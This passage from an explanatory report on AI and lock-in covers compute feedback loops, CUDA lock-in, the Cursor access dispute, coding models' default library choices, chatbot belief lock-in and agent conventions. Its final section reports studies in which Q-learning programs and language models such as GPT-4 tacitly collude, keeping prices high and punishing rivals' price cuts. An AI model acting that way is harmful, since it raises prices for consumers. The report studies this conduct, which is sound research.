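A different choice of input can reverse this result. Estimates of how fast training methods improve range up to tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with nothing else changed, lowers the required gain to about 7%, which is below the rough estimate of 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the requirement again. In a note about the paper, published by the AI evaluation non-profit METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

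The feedback loop can also weaken when AI improves only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each use 50 units of compute, and AI helps researchers improve only the second. Halving the compute for that stage reduces the total from 100 units to 75, and halving it again reduces the total to 62.5. However much AI improves that stage, the total never falls below 50. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to a robot that helps harvest apples, and note that many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

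METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By then, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each further gain of 1% had taken people about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500. METR gave the models the highly optimised program and let them spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. The models made only small contributions.

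The need to run experiments may also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on work other than the final training of its products. A model that generates ten times as many ideas helps less if the company has only enough compute to test twice as many.

### Who keeps the gains

Faster research does not necessarily entrench the company that starts it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several laboratories that learn from one another. Each laboratory has a *reproduction number*, which compares the strength of its own feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. A small advance grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In Burtsev's simplest model, more spending speeds up progress but does not raise the number above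 1.

In one example, two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and also pass on 0.4 of any advance to the other. A breakthrough first puts one laboratory 100 points above the path it would otherwise have followed.

| Development cycle | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 110 | 30 |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | 121 | 9 |

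The total grows by 10% a cycle, although neither laboratory could sustain its advance alone, and the gap between them almost disappears. If they shared nothing and each had a reproduction number of 1.05, the first laboratory's lead would grow by 5% every cycle. The field can therefore speed up without any company getting further ahead, and secrecy can preserve a lead even when it slows the field down.

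In Burtsev's simulations, closed laboratories gradually diverge. The open group makes the fastest progress in the later stages, although it starts with 20% less research effort. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from real laboratories. Still, the model shows that outsiders would need to measure how much of one laboratory's improvement reaches the others and how long that takes.

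### Chips and the buildings that hold them

The market for chips may be much harder to enter than the market for models. Nvidia's chips run programs written with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Researchers often write for CUDA first because most of their colleagues have Nvidia chips, and new buyers choose Nvidia partly to use those programs. Engineers also learn CUDA, and employers look for people who already know it. As with Britain's coal wagons, a replacement for Nvidia's chips has to fit a system that other people own.

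Large buyers can recover the cost of switching chips much sooner than small ones. Suppose another company's chips do the same work for 30% less. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on computing would save $300,000 a year. If rewriting and testing its programs costs $3 million, it would take ten years to recover the money. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year would save $300 million a year, so even if the same work costs it ten times as much, or $30 million, it would recover the money in about five weeks.

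The largest buyers have found alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Programming tools such as PyTorch also let developers write most of their code without targeting a particular chip, though they may still have to tune it for speed. AI coding agents could make it easier to rewrite code for other chips, unless they also favour the software that is already popular. Lock-in to CUDA is therefore probably strongest for universities and small companies.

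Rivalry between AI laboratories does not weaken a supplier they share. If OpenAI overtakes Google and Anthropic then overtakes OpenAI, each laboratory may respond by buying more chips. Fast copying keeps the model market open, so it can also add to the installed base of whichever chip maker supplies most of the laboratories.

Chips may be out of date within a few years, but a data centre's building, cooling and grid connection can remain useful for decades. Owners can replace the chips several times without moving the site, much as railways replaced their track a piece at a time and kept the gauge. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) includes path dependence among the ways AI can amplify environmental harm, and recommends mandatory assessments before any major expansion of infrastructure.

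The owner of a long-lived data centre is not tied to one AI laboratory, because it can replace a tenant that fails. But when new data centres are hard to build, companies that already have sites have an advantage. A rival can copy a training method within months but may wait years for a power connection. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

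Distribution is another layer where the best model may not win. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine and phones, and Microsoft can add an assistant to its office software. A laboratory with a slightly better model has to persuade those people to go elsewhere. The companies that own these channels also rent out much of the world's computing power, so some laboratories depend on competitors for both distribution and computing power.

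### What a customer leaves behind

A developer can sometimes replace one company's model with another's by changing a few lines of code. Connecting a model to calendars, databases and other tools takes more work. If each of five assistants needs its own connector to each of 100 tools, programmers must write 500 connectors. With a common standard, each assistant and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 105.

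Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to external tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The protocol has its own network effect, because tool makers gain more from supporting it when more assistants use it, and assistant makers gain more when more tools support it. The industry could therefore become locked in to the protocol while customers become freer to change assistants. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI when it released the protocol, which fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that smaller firms tend to favour compatibility.

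Many assistants become more useful by storing what they learn about a user's work, family and preferences, and a new assistant starts without this knowledge even if it uses the same protocol. Suppose a customer would need ten hours to teach a new assistant the same things and values that time at £20 an hour. Switching would cost £200, and if the rival's subscription were £5 a month cheaper, the customer would need more than three years to recover that amount. Unlike the cost of learning a keyboard, this cost can rise with every month of use.

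Lock-in is also incomplete here, because much of an assistant's memory is ordinary text. A user can ask the old assistant to write out what it has stored, then give that text to the new one. Switching takes more work for a business, which must grant new permissions, check security and test whether instructions written for one model still work with another.

There is little public evidence on how often any of these customers switch. The best evidence would be records that follow the same customers over time and separate those who leave an assistant from those who only add a second. Changes in which model is most capable are not a measure of switching, since a customer may stay with a model that has fallen to third place if it is good enough and can already find the customer's information.

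### Cutting off access and buying the platform

Cursor is an AI-assisted code editor that lets developers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had merged with the AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) describes the goal as a strong coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Shah and Kalia report that SpaceX completed the purchase in August.

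On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It would not provide future models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor only within a limited time after a change of ownership, and it says it gave the longest notice the contract provided.

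The decision also suits OpenAI commercially, because it sells a competing coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by the market-research firm IDC, argues that the withdrawal makes access to models a means of competing. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, even after it began selling Codex, which somewhat supports its stated reason. But the change of owner also made Cursor part of a rival AI company, so both explanations predict the same timing for a cutoff.

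The cutoff has a similar effect on developers whatever its motive. Cursor made it easy to compare models and switch between them, and developers will lose one of the main options from its built-in menu. According to IDC, they can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, so the cutoff makes switching less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

Nvidia is moving into the distribution of models by buying Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish and download open-weight models, and has promised to leave it open (The Next Web, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). Keeping the site open would be in Nvidia's interest as long as people run those models on its chips. If competing chips became a serious threat, Nvidia would have more reason to favour some users over others. It could do this while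 keeping the site open, for example by making models easiest to install on its own hardware.

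## Feedback loops among AI systems and their users

A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a database often ends up with whichever database the assistant picks. If the programmer publishes the code, later models may be trained on it and pick the same database even more often. This loop could entrench a popular tool even if the leading AI company keeps changing. Similar loops could form between chatbots and their users' beliefs, and among software agents that interact mainly with one another.

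### What coding models choose

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers asked for the initial code for a Python web server, 88% of the answers used Flask, a library (a package of reusable code) from 2010. Only 9% used FastAPI, a 2018 library that was gaining popularity much faster.

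The models also used Python where it was a poor fit. Twist and colleagues described five projects, such as a fast trading platform, for which programmers would normally want a faster language. The models still used Python most often in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and none ever used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. When asked to rank languages for these projects, the same models ranked their most-used language first in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A user may therefore get a better choice of language by asking for advice before asking for code.

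The study's evidence from library counts is weaker. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across 525 test tasks, which Twist and colleagues took as a sign of little variety, but the reference solutions to those tasks used only 34.

Models also write some programming languages better than others. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 programming puzzles to solve in each of nine languages, with one attempt per puzzle in each language. The table shows the strongest and weakest models' results in six of the languages, beside the number of GitHub projects in each language that more than 100 users have starred (bookmarked).

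| Language | GitHub projects | Solved by DeepSeek-V3 | Solved by Qwen3-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 80% | 37% |
| Go | 45,000 | 77% | 33% |
| C | 42,000 | 68% | 22% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71% | 2% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24% | 0% |
| Racket | 450 | 21% | 3% |

Both models did badly in the rarest languages, mostly because their code would not compile. Gu and colleagues call this handicap an "AI productivity tax" on niche technologies. But DeepSeek-V3 did nearly as well in Go as in Python, which has four times as many projects, and better in Rust than in C. The advantage of popularity seems to level off once a model has seen enough examples, and a stronger model may need fewer. In Arthur's model, competing technologies can share a market when their payoffs level off in this way.

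In a second test, coding tools based on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 could see their errors and try again. They built most of 17 applications within one to three attempts when using common combinations of frameworks (ready-made structures for an application). With rarer combinations, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate what AI adds from the advantages popular technologies already had.

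### When the code becomes training data

According to InfoQ (2026), Anders Hejlsberg, who led the design of TypeScript, thinks that AI puts new programming languages at a disadvantage. Models are trained on few examples of a new language, so they are less helpful to its users. Developers then choose other languages, which keeps examples of the new one scarce.

We can use the urn formula to estimate how quickly such a loop might work. Suppose a library has a 60% share of existing code and a model recommends it 80% of the time. This corresponds to a feedback strength γ of about 3.4, since (60/40)^3.4 is about 4 and odds of four to one are 80%. Suppose also that AI writes half of all new code, and that each generation of the model learns only from code written since the last one. The library's future share then depends on what human programmers use in the other half.

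| Model generation | Library's share if people copy its current share | Library's share if people stay at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% |
| 3 | 91% | 79% |

In the first case, the library ends up in nearly all new code. In the second, its share levels off just below 80%, because people keep choosing something else 40% of the time regardless of what the model recommends.

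A new library could have trouble getting started even if people like it. Suppose the library is missing from the model's training data, but half of human programmers choose it. Since people write half the code, the library starts with a 25% share. The next model recommends it only about 2% of the time, so its share settles at about 26%. If 70% of human programmers choose it instead, its share starts at 35% and rises to 40%, 45% and 52% with successive models. Later models recommend it disproportionately often, and its share rises to about 85%. In this example, the library can become dominant without every programmer choosing it, but half of them is not enough.

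The assumption that AI writes half of new code is now plausible. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese article on GitHub's annual survey, reports that agents started more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

The value of γ is much less certain. The studies above measured models' preferences at one time, but γ describes how a preference changes as a library becomes more popular. To estimate it, researchers would need to give successive models the same requests and compare changes in their answers with changes in each library's share of the training data. A model trained on all past code, not just the latest, would change its recommendations more slowly than in the table.

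### Defaults that change with the model

In the newest evidence, a coding agent strongly favoured some products but rarely or never chose some popular ones. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) made 2,430 requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without naming any tools. In some categories it nearly always chose the same product, such as Stripe for 91% of identifiable payment choices. But it never made Redux its first choice for managing an application's data, despite Redux's strong market position. For testing code, it chose Vitest 59% of the time and the older, well-known Jest only 4%.

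Ong and Vikati caution that they cannot tell whether Claude picks a tool because it is good or because it appeared often in training. They also used Claude to identify the tool picked in each answer, and their company, Amplifying, sells such measurements to software companies.

The company later gave the same requests to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Fable's most common choice differed from the earlier study's in six of 19 categories. Fable 5 also wrote custom code instead of using an existing tool in 21% of choices across all categories, up from 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For caching, which means keeping copies of data that a program needs often, Fable 5 wrote its own code 57% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did.

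A model that can write a small tool itself needs popular tools less, which weakens the feedback loop. However, all 16 caches that Fable wrote itself came with a note naming Redis, an established caching product, as the replacement if the application grew. Some users may therefore just adopt the popular product later.

These changes also show how quickly an AI company can alter a default. David's typists had to retrain one at a time, whereas a new model can change what thousands of programmers get from the same request on the day they start using it. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 have the same training cutoff but chose the same tool for only 80% of the requests that Amplifying compared, so training data alone does not seem to determine their choices. An AI company that could steer those choices would be an unusually powerful sponsor for another company's product.

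Studies of programmers suggest that AI can increase the variety of languages and libraries they use. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) estimates that adopting Claude Code raised the number of languages a developer used by 2.5 in the first month, from a previous average of 0.9 a month. The effect fell to 0.7 two months later and faded towards zero in the second half of the year. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that generative AI led programmers to try more new libraries and new combinations of libraries.

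However, the market can become more concentrated even as each programmer becomes more versatile. Suppose ten programmers each use a different language, none of them TypeScript. If AI helps them all add TypeScript, each programmer uses two languages instead of one, but TypeScript accounts for half of all use.

Agents working on existing projects mostly keep the libraries already in use. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests written by agents and found a surprisingly wide range of libraries, but only 1.3% of the requests added a new one to a project. An agent that follows each project's existing choices preserves the variety between projects while keeping old choices in place within them. A model's own defaults should matter most in new projects.

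GitHub's figures give some support to this. @IT reports that TypeScript was the main language in 35% of projects created in 2026 that showed signs of agent use, compared with 24% of those that did not. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* argues that TypeScript suits AI because programmers can declare what kind of data each variable holds, which rules out many mistakes. Developers find that AI works well with it, so they use it again. However, the figures do not separate this effect from other differences between the projects. For instance, people who build websites may be more likely both to use agents and to choose TypeScript.

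The number of people contributing Rust code doubled in the year to September 2026, the fastest growth of any leading language. The models that Twist and colleagues tested in 2025 never chose Rust for the projects that needed speed, so a language can spread even when models don't choose it by default.

### When a chatbot repeats its users' beliefs

Users may treat a chatbot's opinion as independent support for their own, even though the chatbot learned that opinion partly from them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to find out when this double counting could lock in a false belief.

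The model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number, such as the height of a mountain. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements, which alone would eventually lead them to the right answer. The people also tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their reports and announces the result to everyone.

The AI gives each person's stated confidence a trust weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a trust weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking a report at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as strong. Neither side considers that the other may be repeating what it heard.

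An extra unit of confidence in one person's belief adds λ₁ to the AI's confidence. The AI then passes λ₁λ₂ to each of the N − 1 people, so (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units return to the group in total. The threshold is therefore

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

The group's estimates converge on the truth at or below the threshold, but above it they converge on a wrong answer with probability one. With N = 101, there are 100 people, and the threshold falls where both weights are 0.1.

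If both weights are 0.09, the product is 0.81, so repeated confidence fades. If both are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and confidence grows by 21% on each trip around the loop. A measurement then ends up with nearly seven times the weight of one taken ten trips later. People keep collecting good evidence, but it arrives too slowly to outweigh the errors in their first few measurements.

The calculation assumes that the AI adds up people's confidence as if each new person brought fresh evidence, which makes the threshold seem easy to cross for a chatbot with millions of users. If the AI averaged people's reports instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the product would equal λ₂ regardless of the number of users. The group could then get locked into a false belief only if people trusted the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion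 less weight in a larger group. The model shows how a false belief could become locked in, but not whether real chatbots are above the threshold.

### A hundred simulated users and a year of real ones

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent started with an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether a falling population would benefit future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert who summarised the group's opinions, and the agents then revised their own. After 200 rounds, opinions on each of four topics had converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

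This result is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the agents how far to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. The same model also played every part, so its own tendencies could have made the agents converge. Some of the movement was towards cautious wording, which language models often use on complicated subjects.

The researchers looked for evidence from actual users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They removed messages that seemed to come from automated programs and arranged the ideas in the rest into a tree, with related ideas on the same branch. They measured diversity by the typical size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen ideas. A smaller branch meant that people were writing about more similar things. The main analysis covered ideas about morality, politics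 and religion.

Diversity on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. With all subjects included, it fell in both groups.

Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version of a model. They reasoned that other influences on users usually change gradually, so a sharp bend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could study. Other measures mostly agreed, although one bent upwards for the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them. All six of its estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

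Even if the trend in diversity reliably bent at each switch to a new version, that would not show that the full loop was operating. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human writing. If it were better at essays, for example, more students might bring it the same homework question about ethics, and diversity would fall without anybody changing their beliefs. Following the same users makes this explanation less likely, but those users might also find new uses for a better model. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occur.

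An AI company could test the loop directly by giving randomly chosen users a version of its model trained without recent conversations. If their beliefs stayed more varied than those of other users, this would be evidence that training on users' conversations makes beliefs more alike. Researchers would have to ask users what they believe rather than infer it from their conversations, because someone who asks a chatbot about a political idea may not agree with it.

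### Leaving the checking to someone else

People can become dependent on AI without adopting its opinions if they stop checking its work. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses game theory to study how people choose between delegating a task to AI and verifying the result. Relying on AI can make sense for each user while lowering the standard of knowledge that everyone shares. Hila argues that without communication or institutional rules, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not contributing but everyone would be better off if all contributed.

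For example, suppose 100 colleagues share a reference library that they write with AI. Checking an entry takes £3 worth of its author's time and saves each of the 100 people 10p in avoided mistakes, or £10 in total. The author gets back only 10p and so loses £2.90. If everyone checks one entry, each person gains £10 for £3 worth of time, a net gain of £7. But if everyone follows their own interest, nobody checks and they all miss out on that gain.

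Hila calls the outcome "sociotechnical lock-in" and extends Arthur's theory to cover it. However, a switch made in a single day would not last here, though it would on the island. If the colleagues all agreed to check their work one Monday, each would still save £2.90 by stopping on Tuesday. This simple game has only one stable outcome, so the group reaches it whatever its history.

To escape it, the colleagues would need different payoffs. If their employer charged an author £4 for submitting an unchecked entry, checking would be cheaper. Hila likewise expects institutional norms and better communication to prevent some of the bad outcomes, because they commit people to a standard. The equilibria in Hila's account can also shift when circumstances change. For instance, a user who finds several serious mistakes in the AI's output may start checking again.

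History could matter more if checking became easier when others did it. Suppose colleagues who check their work also leave notes that reduce the cost of checking another entry from £3 to 5p. If everyone left notes, each person would gain by checking, because the 10p benefit would exceed the 5p cost. The group could then remain in a state where everyone checks or one where no one does, just as the islanders can keep to either side of the road.

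### Conventions among software agents

Software agents may soon need shared conventions of their own, such as a common name for a product or a format for an invoice. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how groups of language models settle on a convention in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2024 or earlier.

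The researchers paired agents at random and had each choose a name from the same list. Both agents gained points if their names matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could see only its own recent turns and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single name, typically within about 15 rounds.

Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them at the start. Such a *collective bias* can arise from how agents react to a mismatch, which a test of their first choices would not reveal. Suppose agents are equally likely to begin with A or B. After a mismatch, an agent that tried A stays with it 60% of the time, while an agent that tried B stays with it only 50% of the time. Each mismatched pair starts with one agent on A and ends with an average of 1.1, so A tends to spread.

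The researchers then added agents that always used a different name from the established one. A large enough committed minority could overturn the convention. The number needed varied between models and depended on whether the group had settled on a name that its collective bias favoured.

Damon Centola, Baronchelli and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They let ten online groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a picture, then introduced participants who always used another name. The newcomers got the group to switch when they made up at least about a quarter of it, but not when they were fewer.

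A simple model shows how a minority can win over a majority. Suppose everyone outside the committed group uses whichever of two names they have met more often in their last five encounters. Let c be the committed share, and x the share of all choices that go to the new name. The new name stops spreading when

x = c + (1 − c)P(x),

where P(x) is the chance that it appeared in at least three of those five encounters. With a committed share of 15%, x rises only to about 20%. At that point, just 6% of the other participants have met the new name often enough to use it. With a committed share of 20%, each group of converts produces enough further converts for the new name to take over completely.

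| Encounters each participant remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 12 | 24% |

These figures assume a large group. The last figure, for a memory of 12 encounters, also assumes that people choose at random after a tie. It is close to Centola's result, but this does not show that people in the experiment remembered exactly 12 encounters. Participants with longer memories are harder to win over because a run of unusual encounters has less effect on them. A developer who gives agents longer memories may make their conventions harder to change.

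Unlike the people making random errors in the earlier game, the committed agents do not need to persuade one another or wait for a coincidence. One company might run a fifth of the agents in a market and program them all to use its preferred format. In the model with a memory of five, that would be enough to change the convention for everyone. Agents can also settle on conventions that matter more than a name because they cost other people money, as pricing algorithms do when they learn to keep prices high.

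## Pricing algorithms that punish departures from a high price

Software agents that set prices for competing shops can settle on prices well above normal competitive levels. Researchers can simulate such a market, wait for prices to settle, force one agent to charge less and record how every agent responds. They can't run a similar experiment on the world's keyboard layouts or railway gauges, so these simulations give an unusually close view of how a settled outcome returns after a disturbance.

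### Why two sellers might keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the founding experiment. In each round, two sellers simultaneously set prices for similar but not identical products, which cost 1 per unit to make. The original has no currency. For illustration, this section uses pounds and assumes 100 possible customers.

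If both sellers charge the *competitive price*, £1.47, neither can earn more in that round by changing its price alone. Each serves 47 customers and makes about £22 a round. A single owner of both products would charge the *monopoly price*, £1.92. If both sellers charge that, each serves only 36 customers but makes about £34.

A seller that cuts its price to £1.66 while the other stays at £1.92 makes £41 in that round, about £7 more than it would have made without the cut. But if both sellers then charged £1.47 for ever, it would lose more than £11 in every later round compared with not cutting. In *tacit collusion*, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects a price cut to lead to losses like these. Competition law has trouble dealing with tacit collusion because it mainly targets explicit agreements.

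### How the algorithms learn

Calvano and colleagues gave each of two sellers a *Q-learning* algorithm, a simple program that learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each pair of prices the sellers could have charged in the last round and a column for each price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, from £1.43 to £1.97, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price after that pair of prices, with profit discounted by 5% for each round of delay.

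In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the row for the last round's prices.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest entry in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random. Random choices are constant at first and gradually die out.
3. It records its profit and finds the row for the new pair of prices.
4. It updates the entry it has just used:

new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × highest entry in the new row).

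For example, suppose an algorithm makes £32 a round at the current high price, so the table entry for that price is 32/0.05 = £640. The entry for a lower price is £650, so the algorithm cuts its price. It makes £40 that round, but the rival then cuts too, and the highest entry in the new row is £610. The update lowers the £650 entry to about £645. If the same thing happens twice more, the entry falls to £638, and the algorithm goes back to the high price. Nobody has programmed it to expect retaliation, and nothing in its table represents a rival's intentions.

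Training ended once neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 rounds.

### Where prices settled

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. In their main experiment, the sellers gained on average 85% of the extra profit that monopoly would bring compared with competition, which comes to about £32 a round in the example. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, the average gain ranged from about 70% to 90%.

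Most of this gain disappeared when the algorithms had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to a cut. The gain also fell to 16% when the algorithms gave much less weight to future profits. Even that figure overstates the effect, because the competitive price is not one of the 15 prices the algorithms could choose, and rounding up to the next available price would by itself give a gain of about 12%.

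The algorithms started out identical, but only 28% of sessions ended with both sellers charging the same constant price. In 37% they charged different constant prices, and in the rest prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually between two pairs of prices. When both sellers settled on the same price, it ranged from £1.62 to £1.97, and the most common price, £1.78, accounted for only 19% of those cases. The outcome was path-dependent, like the side of the road drivers used on Arthur's island, because random choices during training helped to select one of many stable arrangements.

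### Forcing one algorithm to cut its price

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm in trained pairs to cut its price for a single round. The other algorithm kept following its learned strategy, and the first returned to its own in the next round.

Take the sessions in which both sellers had settled on £1.78, and suppose the forced price is £1.58. On average, prices then move as follows:

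- *Round 1.* One seller charges £1.58. The other still charges £1.78, because its choice depends on the previous round's prices.
- *Round 2.* The rival cuts its price by 13%, to about £1.55. The first seller, now free to choose, also charges about £1.55, although its rival's last price was high.
- *Later rounds.* Both prices gradually rise. In most sessions they are back at the old level after five to seven rounds.

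The size of the forced cut barely affects the prices that follow. These are the average prices in round 2, calculated from the percentage changes that Calvano and colleagues report.

| Forced price in round 1 | First seller in round 2 | Rival in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £1.43 | £1.56 | £1.55 |
| £1.58 | £1.55 | £1.55 |
| £1.74 | £1.55 | £1.55 |

After the smallest cut, of 4p, both sellers lower their prices much further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as a punishment, whereas a system merely returning to its resting point would not overshoot. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the first seller's total future profit by 3% to 4% on average.

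### The time it takes to train

Training took an average of 850,000 rounds at the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would need eight years to complete that many rounds, and its costs and competitors would change long before then.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before training ends, and that firms could train their algorithms in a simulation first. But when the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs then learned to raise prices again in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the old level. This still took tens of thousands of rounds, which would be months if the algorithms set a price every five minutes.

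Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in almost the same market. In each round, each model received the prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or telling it that its competitor was a computer.

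The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. In the first they repeated that profit was the main goal, and in the second they noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices settled above the competitive level under both versions, but they were clearly higher under the first, where total profits came close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues report that the results hold for GPT-5.2, which they tested in February 2026.

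The models' notes give some idea of why. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced a model's notes with a warning against price wars and had it set prices again. Prices rose by about 4p on average, or 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Notes recommending undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. This modest effect is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may have little influence on its choices.

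Fish and colleagues also estimated how closely a language model's price followed its competitor's. When the competitor's price was 20p lower, the model's next price was about 2p lower under the first instructions and less than half a penny lower under the second. The Q-learning algorithms responded to a 20p cut by lowering their own price by 23p. The comparison is rough, because the language models chose these price changes themselves, whereas Calvano and colleagues forced the cut in the Q-learning experiment. But if language models punish price cuts, they seem to do so much more gently than the Q-learning algorithms.

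### Different sellers, and more of them

Real competitors may use different software, and many markets have more than two sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model. They made some sellers "patient" by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and made others short-sighted.

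| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on competitors' prices | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning algorithm still learning | 8% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning algorithm no longer learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
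| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set a high price, and the smaller one tended to follow it. The three-seller result is odd because economic theory predicts that collusion gets harder as sellers are added. Keppo and colleagues note that three sellers took longer to settle, and the expected decline does appear with four and five sellers.

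Extra competitors reduced the profit gain less when sellers used Q-learning algorithms. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. With more exploration, the three-seller gain rose to about 75%. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60% and price cuts were profitable more often.

These results suggest that tacit collusion is most likely in a small market where everyone uses similar software. Germany's petrol stations provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, and found that most came around the time the software became widely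 available.

A station might adopt the software just as its local market was changing for some other reason, which would distort a simple comparison of margins before and after adoption. Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions around any one station. In an earlier working paper, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only for stations with local competition. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted and rose by 28% when both did.

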